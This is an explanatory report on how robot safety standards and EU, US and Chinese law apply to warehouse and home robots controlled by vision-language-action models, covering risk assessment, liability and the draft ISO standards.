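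A count of near misses could penalise careful companies, because robots with better sensors would record near misses that other robots fail to detect. Regulators would therefore do better to compare companies by injuries per hour that their robots spend near people, and to use near misses mainly to check whether one company's robots get safer with each software version.

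## Do industrial robot standards fit a controller that learns and changes tasks?

Injury records can't yet show how safe robots running VLAs are, so buyers and regulators rely on checks before a robot starts work. For industrial robots, those checks mainly follow ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Engineers who use it assess a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place, but anyone who can talk to a robot running a VLA can change its job.

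### How ISO 10218 works

Part 1 of the standard is for robot makers and covers the arm and its controller. Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that turn a robot into a working installation. It covers the whole application: the robot, its gripper, the objects it handles, its task and the space around it.

*ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary from the US standards institute ANSI, defines an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" and notes that Part 1 doesn't address the robot as a complete machine. Robots that can do many jobs are therefore not new, but until now an integrator has chosen one job before anyone worked near the robot.

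An integrator preparing a two-armed wheeled robot to carry totes (plastic storage boxes) in a warehouse would assess its risks in five steps. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), prescribes the same steps for machines in general.

1. Set the limits. The robot will carry closed totes of up to 15 kilograms from the shelves to a packing table, in aisles that trained staff also use. The limits include misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee, such as a worker riding on the base.
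2. List the hazards, such as a tote falling on someone's foot or an arm pinning a person against a shelf.
3. Estimate how severe each injury could be and how likely it is.
4. Decide which risks are too high.
5. Reduce them. Changes to the design come first, then guards and safety functions, then warnings and training.

Part 1 lists the safety functions a robot may need, including the emergency stop, the protective stop, and limits on speed, joint angles and the space the arm may enter. How reliable these functions must be depends on which of two classes the robot is in. According to trade summaries of the standard, a Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms per arm, can push with at most 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is in Class II and has to meet stricter requirements. Lifting 5 kilograms takes about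 50 newtons, so a robot that lifts loaded totes will be in Class II.

The 2025 revision also replaced "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because buyers could take the old term to mean that a robot was safe to stand next to regardless of what it was holding.

To give a robot a new job, an engineer has traditionally switched it to manual mode, taught it the new motion at reduced speed, tested the result and switched it back to automatic. ANSI explains that the mode selector should lock in each position, for example with a key, though access codes can be used instead. A VLA can accept a new task in automatic mode, at working speed and without a key.

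### Asked to clear up broken glass

The tote robot's integrator has set up a shin-height safety scanner and capped the gripper's speed at 1.0 metre per second. A separate safety controller enforces both. A worker drops a glass jar in the aisle and tells the robot, "Clear that up, please." The VLA's training data includes plenty of sweeping. The robot takes a broom from the wall, sweeps the small pieces together, picks up the large ones and carries them to a bin.

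Much of the original protection still works because it doesn't depend on which task the VLA is performing. The emergency stop still stops the robot, the scanner still stops it when someone's legs enter the protective field, and the cap still limits the gripper's speed.

Their settings do depend on it, however. Suppose the arm swings from the shoulder with the gripper 0.8 metres out, moving at its cap of 1.0 metre per second. If the broom sticks out another metre, its head is 1.8 metres from the shoulder and moves at

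1.0 × 1.8 / 0.8 = 2.25 metres per second

With the reaction and braking times from the earlier separation example, the protective distance rises from 1.19 to 1.50 metres. The controller also has to measure that distance from the head of the broom, but its settings assume that nothing extends beyond a tote. The worker may also be kneeling to help and reaching along the floor, below the scanner's plane.

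Other parts of the assessment no longer apply at all:

- **The tool.** The integrator checked the contact force with a blunt-edged tote, not a shard, which the gripper may also drop when the robot stops.
- **The path.** The robot was meant to travel between the shelves and the packing table. Glass can land anywhere, and the bin may be beside the canteen door.
- **The foreseeable uses.** The integrator could argue that the manual allows only totes. But the Machinery Regulation's definition of foreseeable misuse includes use that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Asking a robot that understands speech to clean up a spill seems very predictable. So do a great many other requests, and no integrator could list them all.
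- **The validation.** The robot may have failed to grip a broom when the integrator tested it. If a software update later makes it better at using tools, it can create hazards that the original robot was too clumsy to cause.

Testing every task would take far too long. If a VLA can handle 200 kinds of object in 10 ways at 50 places in the warehouse, there are 100,000 combinations to test. At ten minutes each, testing them all once would take almost two years of round-the-clock work, and the developer may release a new model every few weeks.

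The integrator could instead use a simple program that accepts only commands of the form "move tote A to place B". This would block requests to pick up glass, but it would also remove most of the reason to buy a robot with a VLA. Having a second model judge each request would be less restrictive, but that model would also have to catch indirect requests such as "make the aisle safe", which could lead the robot to pick up glass. Its errors would be as hard to measure as those of a learned people detector.

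### Which standard covers which machine?

The tote robot also needs a standard for its wheeled base, because ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of a moving base. The table lists the main industrial standards and drafts.

| Machine | Standard | Stage | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robot arm | ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Published in 2025 | Hazards of a moving base |
| Driverless truck | ISO 3691-4 | Published | Balancing robots |
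| Industrial mobile robot (US) | ANSI/A3 R15.08 | All three parts published | It is a US standard, not an international one |
| Industrial mobile robot (international) | ISO 26058-1 | Working draft | Driverless trucks and balancing robots |
| Balancing robot | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft | Any use outside industrial workplaces |
| Service and industrial robots, common requirements | ISO 25874 | Second working draft | Robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 (for service robots) already covers |

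The stages given for the three drafts come from ISO's mid-2026 listings. Each draft still needs more rounds of comments and voting, so none is likely to be finished by December 2026. Serbia's standards institute, ISS, says the comment period on the mobile-robot draft closed on 18 December 2025. Its German counterpart, DIN, lists a parallel European version of the balancing-robot standard and says work on that version began in January 2026.

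The drafts for mobile and balancing robots are both type C standards, which set requirements for one kind of machine. ISO 25874 is a type B standard, which covers matters that several kinds of machine share. It could give makers of unusual robots something to follow while they wait for a standard of their own.

The new third part of the US series, from the trade group Association for Advancing Automation (A3), covers users' responsibilities in daily operation, Automation World reports. This helps in the glass case because the person who changes the robot's task is a user, who may never have met the integrator. For mobile and balancing robots, ISO has so far drafted only ISO 25785-1, which covers the robot itself. A separate second part is planned on integrating the robot into an application.

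ISO's draft standard for balancing robots excludes robots whose travel speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. A humanoid could therefore leave the standard's scope when it switches from walking by itself to full remote control, even though it would be just as heavy if it fell. The draft also applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access, which includes a warehouse but probably not a supermarket during opening hours.

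The drafts also leave out hazards from handling dangerous loads, such as acids or molten metal. This limit is sensible for a machine that only carries boxes, but a robot with a VLA might pick up a leaking bottle of drain cleaner when asked to tidy a shelf, and the standard for its type might contain no guidance for its maker.

### Would extending the standards be enough?

One view is that the existing approach already fits, because standards govern the safety functions and don't cover the task software. Novanta, which helps write the balancing-robot standard, says the standard aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them, partly so that it can accommodate advances in AI-driven control. Agility applies the same idea by using a separate safety controller.

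The argument is strongest for the emergency stop, which works the same way for every task. It is weaker for separation distances and force limits, because a safety controller can be independent of the VLA and still use the wrong values, as it would when the tote robot picks up the broom. Writing safety requirements as outcomes doesn't solve this, because an assessor still has to know which tasks the outcomes should hold for.

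A second view is that the standards need substantial additions for balance and mobility. Prather and Keller (2025) make this case in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, for a study group of IEEE, the engineers' association. They write that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stay upright without power. The average humanoid in the group's survey is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. If it fails, it may trap anything or anyone underneath, which could include a toddler in some places. The study group considers stability the main obstacle to deployment and warns that "simply extending current safety requirements will not be enough".

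The study group wants ASTM, a US standards organisation, to lead on test methods, IEEE on performance metrics and ISO on safety thresholds. This division makes sense because a safety threshold is of little use without an agreed test. For instance, if ISO required a humanoid to stay upright after a push of a given size, two laboratories might push it at different heights and reach opposite results.

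There may also be little research to build on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most were about physical safety. Fewer dealt with standards, and Sárosi found that researchers were slow to take up the key ones.

The case for these additions is strong, but they wouldn't solve the glass problem, because the tote robot has wheels and doesn't need to balance. Even if it met every part of the US series of mobile-robot standards, it could still pick up a glass shard whose risk nobody had assessed.

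Prather and Keller assess humanoids by application, sector by sector, and conclude that existing guidance is enough for some uses, while others need new standards. But they also describe humanoids as generalists that work among untrained people in places nobody designed for automation. This comes close to the most radical view, that assessment by application fails altogether for a general-purpose machine. They add that some future humanoids will hold people, for instance to help someone out of bed, which goes beyond what the standard for collaborative applications covers.

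A workable compromise would be to assess a set of limits instead of a list of tasks. The integrator would fix the robot's top speed, reach, heaviest load and permitted areas, and show that people are protected whatever the VLA does within those limits. This works well for quantities such as load and speed, which ordinary sensors can measure without the robot having to identify anything.

It works poorly for hazards that depend on what an object is. A wrist sensor can weigh a piece of glass but can't detect that it is sharp. A short list of objects the robot may carry near people would be more reliable if something other than the VLA identified them, such as a barcode reader for the totes. The robot could then clear the glass only after a supervisor had closed off the aisle.

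An even simpler, mechanical solution is a gripper that fits only the rim of a tote. It can't pick up a broom, a knife or a piece of glass, however the VLA interprets the instruction. The robot loses most of its versatility, but that might be a worthwhile tradeoff in a warehouse that moves totes all day.

### What European machinery law requires

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. European Union law sets essential health and safety requirements, and a machine that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer can take another route but must then prove compliance itself. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until the new harmonised standards appear, companies should assess risks against current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology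 to avoid liability.

The Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace risks in Europe. Several of the regulation's requirements are directly relevant to the broken glass example.

The clearest rule concerns machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy. The control system of such a machine must not make it act "beyond its defined task and movement space". If the manufacturer has defined the task as moving totes, the robot must not sweep up glass, even if it could do so safely. A manufacturer could define the task as "general warehouse work", but would then have to assess the risks of all the work that covers. The rule therefore doesn't ban general-purpose robots, but it makes manufacturers responsible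 for the full range of work they advertise.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation also covers control devices that can trigger several different actions. The machine must clearly display the chosen action and, where necessary, wait for confirmation. On a natural reading, a microphone is such a device, so a robot told to sweep up broken glass should show that instruction on a screen and wait for someone to approve it. This would catch misheard instructions but do less to stop dangerous ones, because the worker who asked for the glass to be cleared would probably approve the request.

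Neither the robot nor its operator may change the safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. For example, a VLA must not shrink its own protective field because the robot keeps stopping while it sweeps. Objects the robot is holding must also not fall or fly off, which would be hard to ensure when the gripper is full of broken glass.

Whether these rules apply to a typical VLA depends on what "self-evolving" means. Most VLAs learn during development and then run with fixed weights until the next update. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that any system that has been through machine learning is self-evolving, because its unpredictable behaviour arose in training and shows up in use. The opposing argument is that a model with fixed weights isn't evolving. The regulation partly supports this, since it requires manufacturers to assess hazards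 from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which suggests change after the sale. The consultancy's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a fixed network is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning. A court or official guidance will have to settle the question.

The answer also affects who checks the machine. For most machinery, manufacturers can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an independent assessor. Two of them are safety components with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. A camera-based people detector that stops the robot would need an independent assessor if fixed networks count as self-evolving. A VLA that only moves totes would not, because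 it performs no safety function. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep the VLA out of the safety function, besides the difficulty of proving that it is reliable.

### When software changes after the sale

The Machinery Regulation treats some changes as a "substantial modification". A company that makes one takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine or the affected part. A change qualifies only if it meets all of these conditions:

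- Someone makes it by physical or digital means after the machine is on the market or in use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

The request to clear the glass probably doesn't qualify, since it changes no hardware or software. Nor does a routine update that the manufacturer planned from the start. But the manufacturer has to consider risks over the machine's whole foreseeable lifetime, including risks from digital changes it foresees. Before selling its robots, a company that plans to send them a new VLA every month therefore has to assess models it hasn't trained yet. It can do this only by showing that the robot's fixed limits protect people whatever the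 next model does.

A warehouse that trains the VLA on its own recordings may make a substantial modification to the robot without realising it. For example, if the new version learns to use box cutters and the warehouse then needs extra scanners and a different stopping rule to protect its staff, the warehouse could become legally responsible for the robot's design. It probably isn't equipped to take on that responsibility.

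The regulation also requires records that would help after an accident. A machine must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, and it must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Self-evolving machines with software-based safety systems must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. An investigator could learn from this data why a people detector didn't stop the robot, but the regulation doesn't require an equivalent record of why the VLA moved the arm. Authorities can request the decision data only to check whether the machine complied with the safety requirements.

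### How the AI Act applies to robots

The EU's AI Act sets rules for AI systems, with the strictest for those it classes as high-risk. A learned safety component in a robot was due to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July, so the AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

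DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the end of double assessments in *AI omnibus* (2026) and estimated that it would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Writing for the trade unions, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves safeguards unresolved for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record of what went wrong.

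Their concern about the delay is fair, but moving machinery out of the AI Act didn't cause most of it. The same law also postponed the high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products to August 2028. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation's recording duty would also cover their forklift if its braking system counts as self-evolving. The larger uncertainty is what requirements the Commission will write, and EUROGIP notes that the effect depends on their precise content. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, describes the change for machinery as a late proposal that remained contentious for a long time.

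The new requirements have to reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after the sale and reporting serious incidents. Manufacturers would have to tell the authorities when a high-risk system seriously injured someone, which could provide some of the information missing from the injury records.

A VLA might not be covered by these requirements. The revised AI Act counts a component as a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure would endanger people. A VLA whose failure could swing a heavy arm into someone seems to meet the second test. But an AI system in a product is high-risk only if the product also needs an independent assessment, and a robot with a conventional scanner and a VLA outside the safety function generally doesn't need one. If such a robot injured someone, the incident might never enter the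 reporting system. The Commission could close this gap by extending the reporting duty to any robot with a learned controller, though that may require a change in the law.

### The United States and China

US workplace law places its main duties on employers, after they have bought the machine. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires them to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. OSHA, which enforces the Act, has general rules on guarding machines and on cutting their power during maintenance, but no standard specifically for robots. ISO 10218 and the A3 standards are voluntary, but inspectors can use them as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and has a practical way of reducing it.

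In the glass case, OSHA would therefore look at the warehouse, including whether its managers let staff give the robot any instruction they liked or trained them to use it only for totes. The third part of the A3 series could matter here because it describes what a careful user does. The law does much less before an accident. A robot maker needs no federal approval to sell a humanoid to a warehouse. The general duty also protects only a company's own employees, so it wouldn't cover a customer who walked in.

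China is moving towards binding product rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft plan that includes grading what humanoids can do and giving each one a unique identifier. Xinhua also reports that the industry ministry opened a one-week consultation, from 3 to 9 December, on whether to start writing mandatory national standards, including one on the mechanical safety of humanoids.

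China accounts for more than half of the world's humanoid robot models, according to the ministry. If China's mechanical safety standard takes effect before ISO finishes its standard for balancing robots, many manufacturers will have to design for the Chinese rules first, and ISO may find it harder to agree on different limits.

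## What changes when the robot works in a home?

Industrial robot standards depend heavily on who can enter the building. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the draft of common rules for industrial and service robots, defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts their access. People of any age or ability may use a service robot, and several of these people may be in the same kitchen.

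### Home and warehouse compared

| Condition | Warehouse | Home |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly trained adults | Children, frail residents, and visitors who have never seen the robot |
| Animals | Rarely any | Pets that sleep on the floor or chase moving things |
| Zones | Marked lanes, gates, aisles that staff can close | None, and residents need the same rooms as the robot |
| Floor | Mostly flat and clear | Stairs, rugs, toys, wet tiles |
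| Supervision | A safety manager and scheduled maintenance | Usually nobody with training |
| Tasks | An integrator assesses them in advance | The owner asks for new ones every day |

In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at a South Korean institute, argues that makers can't treat these conditions as edge cases. In Lee's view, a robot that is safe only around healthy adults in standardised rooms isn't really a domestic robot. Small children and frail adults are the people most likely to be at home all day, and ISO's contact limits aren't based on tests of either group.

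Stairs make stopping harder. If a humanoid is halfway down a staircase when it detects a child, it can't sit on the floor, and it falls if it cuts its power. A 30-kilogram robot that falls down a 2.7-metre-high flight of stairs releases about 800 joules, while the impact limit for a person's chest is about 1.6 joules. The simplest precaution is to keep the robot off the stairs whenever anyone is on or below them, but that requires it to detect people on another floor.

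The lack of a safety manager matters most after something breaks. If a protective function fails at a rate λ and somebody checks it every T hours, the robot spends an average fraction of about

λT / 2

of its time without that protection. At one failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d, a daily check keeps this to about 0.001%. A yearly check lets it rise to 0.4%, so in a fleet of 10,000 home robots, about 44 would be unprotected at any moment. Few families will test a people detector every morning, so the robot has to test itself and refuse to work if the test fails.

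Nobody in a home does the integrator's job either. A warehouse integrator can see the shelves and talk to the staff, but the maker of a home robot has to assess the risks of rooms it has never seen and requests nobody has made yet, some of which may come from young children.

### The robots on offer

NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, is the home humanoid with the most published detail. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month with a six-month commitment, according to Merritt (2026). Buyers pay a $200 deposit to join a waiting list. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected the first US homes to receive one at the end of 2026 (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*).

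Other companies are further behind or have published less. The Robot Report, a trade publication, wrote that the heads of Figure and Tesla had both announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026. Tesla has since postponed customer deliveries of Optimus to late 2027, citing problems with hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Both companies' earlier robots were much heavier than NEO. Figure 02 weighs 70 kilograms and the second-generation Optimus 57, according to heise's *1X shows humanoid robot Neo for domestic use*.

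The specifications below come from 1X's *NEO*. The comparisons use the contact limits and the spring model described earlier.

| Property | Specification | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 66 lb (30 kg) | Less than a quarter of Digit 5's 129 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | Limit for walking into an adult's chest: 0.43 m/s |
| Top running speed | 6.2 m/s | More than 14 times that chest limit |
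| Top hand speed | 8.0 m/s | Limit for a face, if only 1 kg of the arm adds to the blow: 0.26 m/s |
| Maximum lift | 154 lb (70 kg) | A force of about 690 N; limit for a trapped hand: 140 N |
| Head injury criterion | Below 250 | No direct equivalent in the contact limits |

1X has built several protections into its robot. A soft polymer lattice surrounds the body, joint covers keep fingers out, and motors move the limbs through tendons, which keeps the moving parts light. The hands also have touch sensing and force control. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, notes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

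NEO's specifications show that it can move fast, although Merritt describes it as slow. Software must therefore keep it slow near people, which makes the speed cap a safety function. Padding alone isn't enough, because it would have to compress by about 11 centimetres to keep the force within 280 N if NEO walked into someone's chest at 1.4 metres per second. The force of a fall also drops less than proportionally with mass. In the earlier calculation, a stiff 60 kg humanoid falling on someone lying on the floor produced about 5,000 N. Halving the mass reduces that only to about 3,500 N, before allowing for padding.

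The head injury criterion (HIC) comes from car-crash research. It is the highest value, over any short interval of a blow, of

(t₂ − t₁) · ā^2.5

where t₂ − t₁ is the length of the interval in seconds and ā is the head's average acceleration over it, in multiples of gravity. For a 15-millisecond interval, a HIC of 250 corresponds to about 49 times gravity. Accelerating an adult's head that hard takes about 2,100 N, or 16 times ISO's forehead limit. The two measures have different purposes, since HIC estimates the risk of serious head injury and the ISO limit marks the onset of pain. A value below 250 is reassuring about the worst outcomes, but 1X's specification doesn't give the speed of the blow, the part of the robot that struck or the size of the dummy.

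### Remote operators and excluded tasks

Sources disagree about how much NEO does by itself. 1X describes it as autonomous by default, with a company employee available at scheduled times to guide it through chores it doesn't know. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that people wearing virtual-reality headsets controlled it throughout a demonstration for The Wall Street Journal. A year later, the Russian magazine Computerra (October 2026) still described the robot on sale as working under such an operator. These accounts may cover different versions, and 1X has not published what share of its hours NEO spends in each mode.

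An operator can recognise a child under a blanket, but may not react in time. If the video, the operator's reaction and the return signal together take one second, someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.6 metres closer before it responds. Operators also work only in the hours the owner chooses. Ynetnews' *NEO* adds that owners can have faces blurred and can bar operators from driving the robot into rooms such as bedrooms. These are reasonable answers to the privacy concerns that led OECD's *Privacy Risks Highlighted as 1X Technologies Launches NEO Humanoid Robot for Homes* (2025) to list the launch as a hazard. But if the robot could still enter a barred room by itself, no operator would be watching when it was near a frail person in bed.

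Bernt Børnich, the founder of 1X, told The Wall Street Journal that the company's NEO robot is not allowed to pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy. This rule removes some of the worst hazards, provided that the robot recognises them. 1X advertises that NEO can unload the dishwasher, which usually contains knives, so either the owner has to take them out first or NEO has to identify every one. The weight limit also depends on software, because the robot can lift as much as many adults weigh.

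Makers can restrict who uses or comes near a robot, as well as what it is used for. The *Safety Warning* for temi, a household robot on wheels, forbids children to operate it without constant adult supervision and tells owners to keep pets away from it. An owner who is away at work all day can't enforce these rules.

A more practical restriction is to run the robot only while everyone is out. 1X already suggests that owners schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home. An empty flat is the closest a household can get to a fenced cell, but someone may come home early, and this restriction rules out tasks such as helping a person get dressed.

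### ISO 13482 and its revision

The main international standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482. Its current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers three types: mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots that support or help move the body, and robots that carry people. It excludes toys, medical devices, industrial and military robots, flying and water-borne robots, and anything faster than 20 kilometres per hour. A home humanoid fits most naturally under mobile servant robots, but NEO can run at 6.2 metres per second (22 kilometres per hour), so its maker would have to cap its speed to keep it within the standard.

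The 2014 edition left a large gap on collisions. ISO said that exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts did not yet exist. It published contact limits two years later, but only for industrial robots.

ISO has been revising the standard for several years. These changes come from its draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), which national standards bodies voted on in late 2024, so the final text may differ.

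| Subject | 2014 edition | 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Robots covered | Personal care robots | Stationary, mobile and wearable service robots, for personal and professional use |
| Robots that carry people | Included | Removed |
| Pets and property | Included where appropriate | Scope limited primarily to human safety |
| Cybersecurity, data protection and riding in lifts | No separate clauses | New clauses |

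Dropping pets from the scope is a step backward for a household standard. A cat asleep behind a robot's foot could be hurt, and it could also make the robot fall on a child. A maker would still have to consider the fall, but could now more easily leave out the danger to the cat.

A footnote in the draft also tells makers to check whether data from two of the standards it cites suits a robot's intended users, "especially for elderly people and children". One of these standards is ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 metres per second walking speed used in separation calculations. The warning is right, but a maker who finds the data unsuitable still has to obtain better data.

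In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* was still a final draft in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition remained current. The draft's contents list includes collisions, physical contact, stability, force control, "autonomous decisions and actions", and a mandatory annex on how reliable each safety function must be.

Lee considers the revision inadequate. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, he argues that people and robots change each other's behaviour, so safety depends on more than the machine. For example, a resident might step back to let the robot pass and trip over the dog, without the robot touching either of them. According to Lee, the standard mentions hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but sets no binding criteria or test methods for hazards that arise from the interaction between people and robots.

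The draft has a section on verification for most hazards, including autonomous decisions, so it would be wrong to complain that the standard has no tests at all. A separate technical report, ISO/TR 23482-1, covers test methods for the 2014 edition. But BSI, the British standards body, explains that the manufacturer decides which of those tests to run and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment, and may use others instead. Two makers could therefore test similar robots quite differently. Lee's narrower point holds up well. A crash dummy can measure a blow, but it can't show whether a person would get confused and step into the robot's path.

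Lee also objects that older adults, often the intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. The committee has to decide whose way of walking counts as normal, and without older adults it may choose that of a brisk walker. One member of the working group, writing for the testing company Intertek (2026), describes joining after seeing robots serve guests in hotels and restaurants in China and Japan. That experience is useful, but a restaurant has staff on hand and few guests who need help standing up. The committee does not appear to have answered Lee publicly.

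A laboratory could test for some of what Lee asks for. It could furnish a flat, have actors follow scripts based on how toddlers, wheelchair users and people with dementia move, and count how often the robot comes too close or blocks someone's way. The test would miss many situations, but it would let buyers compare robots under the same conditions.

### Through industry or straight to the home?

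Agility Robotics wants to prove that its robots are safe in workplaces before bringing them into homes. In a Bloomberg story republished by Claims Journal, its chief business officer said that "the path to getting to the home is through industry", and that robots need to be able to work close to people. Starting in warehouses has advantages because workers are trained, managers can close an aisle after a near miss, and the robots all do similar work, so engineers can compare their records.

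So far the route has produced little experience. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment site's analysis of Agility's stock-market filing, counts nine committed facilities but only one deployment that a customer has confirmed, and three robots at the flagship customer. The Bloomberg story had described Agility as operating in all nine. Three robots working 20 hours a day would take 137 years to log the 3 million clean hours that support performance level d. Agility also has an order for 1,000 robots from a single related company, with shipments due in 2027. If the order goes through, those robots could log the same hours in five months.

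Weak demand may also be a problem. The IFR lists the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry, among the obstacles to humanoids. If factories buy few of them, companies on this route will wait a long time for their evidence.

Even millions of hours of warehouse operation would include no toddlers and hardly any stairs. Those hours would also come from a different robot, because one built to lift crates all day is likely to be too heavy for a living room. The warehouse evidence most relevant to a home concerns what the two robots share, such as the safety controller, the self-tests and the way the company investigates incidents.

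1X has chosen to start in homes. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, the company believes homes are the best place to train a general-purpose robot because they expose it to so much variety. The safety argument is that a light, soft robot does less damage when it makes a mistake. Lee gives some support to starting in homes, noting that companies reportedly pay people around the world to record their chores so that robots can train on real household variety.

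Families who buy the first robots take part in testing them. An adult can agree to that in exchange for help with the laundry, but a visiting child can't. The Robot Report makes the same distinction between trained warehouse staff and the consumers, children and pets in a home. Varied training data doesn't ensure caution either, since recordings of people doing chores contain few examples of what a robot should do when a baby crawls up behind it.

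The home route is easier to defend if makers move to each new stage only after the robot has worked safely in the one before. A robot could begin in empty homes, then work around adults who have agreed to it, and only later around children, with the safety controller capping its hand speed from the start. The industrial route needs a similar step at the end, because a good record in warehouses can't replace a first trial in an occupied home.

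### Who answers for an injury?

Suppose a home robot turns around with a laundry basket and knocks over a visiting grandmother, who breaks her hip. She never bought the robot or agreed to any terms. Depending on the cause, she might have a claim against the maker, the company whose employee was steering it, or her daughter, who told the robot to hurry.

In the European Union, her claim against the maker will soon rest on a new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Under both, an injured person has to show a defect, the damage and a link between them, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Several changes matter for a robot with a learned policy:

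- Software counts as a product, whether it comes with the robot or separately. A company that supplies a defective VLA for another company's robot can be liable alongside the robot's maker.
- A court deciding whether the robot was defective must consider its ability to go on learning after the sale, as well as its reasonably foreseeable use.
- A maker generally can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arrived later if it came from an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety.
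- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect.
- When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown it to be likely.

The last two rules would help the grandmother most, because she cannot examine a neural network. The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that most member states have allowed. This argument would be weak if a detector had missed a child, since researchers published evidence of this bias in 2019. If a defect and the daughter's instruction both contributed to the fall, the maker would still owe the grandmother full compensation, though it might be able to recover part of it from the daughter.

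Unlike liability law, which applies after an injury, product safety law is meant to prevent one. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, in force since December 2024, requires makers to report accidents in which a consumer product causes death or serious harm to health. In a recall, the company must normally offer at least two of three remedies: repair, replacement or refund. For a robot, the repair could be a software update, which is quick but hard for an owner to check. The reporting duty doesn't depend on whether a VLA counts as high-risk AI, so injuries in homes could enter official records that similar injuries in warehouses might not enter.

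It is less clear whether the Machinery Regulation also applies. It excludes household appliances that EU law on electrical or radio equipment already covers, and a maker could argue that the exclusion covers a chore robot with Wi-Fi. The ISO 13482 draft includes an annex that matches it to the Machinery Regulation, evidently because the regulation is expected to cover at least some service robots.

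In the United States, a home robot needs no more federal approval before sale than a warehouse robot does, but the Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall afterwards. Makers, importers and sellers must notify the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Claims for compensation fall mainly under state law, which usually allows them for faulty design or manufacture and for inadequate warnings. Courts have not settled whether software alone is a product, but this matters less for a robot because the machine plainly is one. If an employee was steering the robot when it hit someone, the victim could also argue that the employee was negligent, and employers are generally liable for such negligence.

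Companies may try to limit these claims by contract. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) restrict NEO to personal, domestic use and cap the company's liability under those terms at the $200 deposit. They also describe all published specifications, which would include the head injury figure, as a general illustration and not a warranty. Separate terms apply once the customer buys the robot. A cap like this would probably do little to block an injury claim, and the grandmother never signed the contract. The commercial code that nearly all US states have adopted presumes that limits on compensation for personal injury from consumer goods are unconscionable, and the EU directive forbids them outright.
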